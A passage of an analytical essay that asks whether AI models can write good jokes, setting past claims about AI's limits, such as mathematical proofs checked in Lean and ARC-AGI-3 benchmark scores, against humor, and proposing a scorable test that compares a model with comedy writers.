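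In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way to write out an answer at great length so that a checker can catch a false one by reading only a few characters. Moshkovitz noted that the new code was neither of the two well-known ones, the long code and the short code, and called it "alien craziness".

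Most human mathematics extends what people had already invented, so a defender of the essay could dismiss the model's new code as one more member of a known family only by dismissing most mathematics too. The essayist's examples of real novelty are Mendelian inheritance, quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry, and by that standard nearly all scientists only extend old patterns. The essay also gives no method for telling in advance whether an idea opens a new direction, so its defenders can describe any new success as an extension of something. Moshkovitz was writing on the first night, before anyone had fully understood the proofs, so her description may change, but Lean's check of the proof does not depend on it.

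The argument is weaker still for jokes, which rarely need a new concept. The caption "Can you please pass the cow?" relies on familiar things, coffee and milk. The jokes the essayist collected, such as the one about an element on the "weakly table", fail because they are lame puns on a familiar formula, not because they lack a new dimension. The essayist also credits models with a superhuman gift for parody and quotes a mock-philosophical complaint about French fries. Parody is a kind of humor, so the claim that AI "isn't funny" applies only to short original jokes written on request and judged by one reader.

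### Claims with a test attached

Some claims about what AI can't do are backed by test scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

The scores depended heavily on the setup. In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings they turned on without changing the model. One let the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed long conversations so that they still fit in its context window. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the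 first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the next model's September results on both setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

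| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The claim that AI couldn't solve these games was right in March, but by September it was either wrong or still partly right, depending on the setup. Either setup can be defended, since the standard one treats every company's model alike and the adapted one lets the model remember its own thinking, as human players do. The gap between them, about 30 points in November, matters for humor because nearly all the jokes that led people to call models unfunny came from a plain request, with no attempt to find the settings that bring out a model's best.

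Scott Alexander, a blogger, also set clear terms when he bet a reader $100 in June 2022 that image generators would soon handle scenes with several related parts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. They wrote down five such prompts, and Alexander would win if a model got at least three right in every detail by June 2025, with ten tries at each. He declared victory after three months, using a Google model that would not draw people, so he had replaced the people with robots. Although the bet specified the prompts, the deadline and the number of tries, readers disputed whether these counted as the same scenes, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he announced that he had won after all, with a newer model from OpenAI.

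Another way to check such claims is to give newer models the questions that older ones got wrong. Before proposing the bet, Alexander had retried questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published as failures of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that GPT-3 answered many of them correctly. Later models may have been trained on the published questions and the discussion of them, so new questions of the same kind would be better evidence. Humor has few such lists of failures. The closest is probably Hessel and colleagues' explanation task, on which GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.

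Careful observers of mathematics have also made statements that soon became outdated. On April 13, 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged that no single new AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. The unit distance result came five weeks later. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner in November whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He recalls answering that nobody could be sure of such things anymore. He woke the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

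### Does the record carry over to humor?

One reading of this record is that the claim about jokes will prove false, as earlier claims about AI's limits did. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that many prominent claims about tasks only people could do had quickly proved false, and that lasting benchmarks had become difficult to make. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics respond to each success by denying that they ever doubted it, then name the next thing AI can't do. Binsted noticed in 1996 that humor had become the next thing after chess.

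The problem with this argument is its sample, because observers can only see a claim fail if it came with a test. Suppose that experts made 30 claims in 2022, that 12 had a clear test, and that 11 of those 12 have since failed. The 92% failure rate describes only the 12 testable claims. The other 18 may be vague because they concern abilities that are hard to measure. Most claims about humor also lack a clear test.

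Another interpretation is that models succeeded first at tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model's ARC-AGI-3 result but expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

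A plausible reason for such a gap is that a proof checker is a perfect judge, so a developer can let a model make a vast number of attempts and keep the one that works. Aaronson estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for its 2026 solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, and Lean could confirm that the proof was correct. With jokes, most of the attempts would be wasted because the judge is unreliable. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with human taste, picking the best of a million jokes by those scores gains about as much as picking the best of eight or nine with a perfect judge.

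The Unique Games proof shows the difference between the two kinds of task. Its mathematics passed Lean, but Moshkovitz said the paper was so horribly written that nobody could read it without AI help, with irrelevant citations and much left unexplained. This was one reader's judgment from one evening, and OpenAI may not have cared much about the prose. But an explanation, like a joke, only works if a reader understands it, and Lean can't test for that.

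Results on jokes fit the same pattern. Models have beaten people at writing valid riddles, a task where success can almost be checked, but not at writing the funniest answers in Oogiri.

Laughter is a check on humor, though it is slow, noisy and different for each audience. The checkability argument therefore goes too far if it implies that humor has no check. After training on readers' votes, GPT-4o chose among cartoon captions about as well as professional experts. Models also learned to write fluent prose in nearly any style by imitation, without a proof checker. Narad and colleagues found that training on mathematics and science made models better at explaining jokes, so progress on checkable tasks can improve performance on others.

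The record of such claims therefore gives almost no support to the view that models will never write good jokes. It suggests that their jokes will improve later and less evenly than their proofs, at a pace that depends on how easily developers can find out what makes people laugh. Kapoor and colleagues also treat their result as provisional and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

### A claim about humor that someone could score

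Rich's forecast needs only a few additions. A scorable version might run: "By the end of 2028, no model that the public can use will win half of its comparisons with professional comedy writers." The test could go like this:

1. On the day, an organizer picks 200 news headlines from the past week, so that neither side can have prepared.
2. Ten working comedy writers take 20 headlines each and submit one joke per headline. They may throw away as many drafts as they like.
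3. The model also submits one joke per headline. Its developers may use any prompts, settings and number of drafts, but no person may choose among the drafts.
4. Ten people from a named population, such as American adults under 40, compare each pair without knowing the source. The jokes appear in the same plain format.
5. A referee whom both sides accepted in advance removes any joke with an earlier published version and settles disputes.

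With 2,000 votes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because votes on the same pair of jokes are not independent. A model that won 45% would clearly have lost. Rich's claim as worded is harder to test, since "any writer" includes the best one. Each writer would get only 200 votes, with a margin of about 7 points, and the top writer might just have been lucky. Checking that would take a second round with new jokes.

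The result could depend on who rates the jokes. *The Parallax View* (Veale, 2026) treats disagreement as part of how jokes work, since a comedian can play one part of an audience against another. A joke that a fifth of the raters love and the rest dislike would lose most of its comparisons, but a comedian who could fill a room with people like that fifth would still choose it. The reception of Aaronson's headline about the Riemann hypothesis also depended on its audience. He used "stochastic parrots", an old insult for language models, sarcastically, but people on social media took it literally and scolded him.

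Karpathy's complaint is much easier to check. Someone could repeat Jentzsch and Kersting's thousand requests with a named model and calculate the effective number of distinct jokes. If the result were near 3, he would be right about that model and that request. Asking for a joke on a different topic each time in a second run would show how much of the repetition came from the request.

Coxon and his colleagues had the model, so they could have tested their disagreement in an afternoon by comparing its jokes with professional ones that both sides presumably could have agreed on. But the only raters within reach would have been Anthropic's staff, so even a clear win for the model would have shown only that people who work at Anthropic found it funny.
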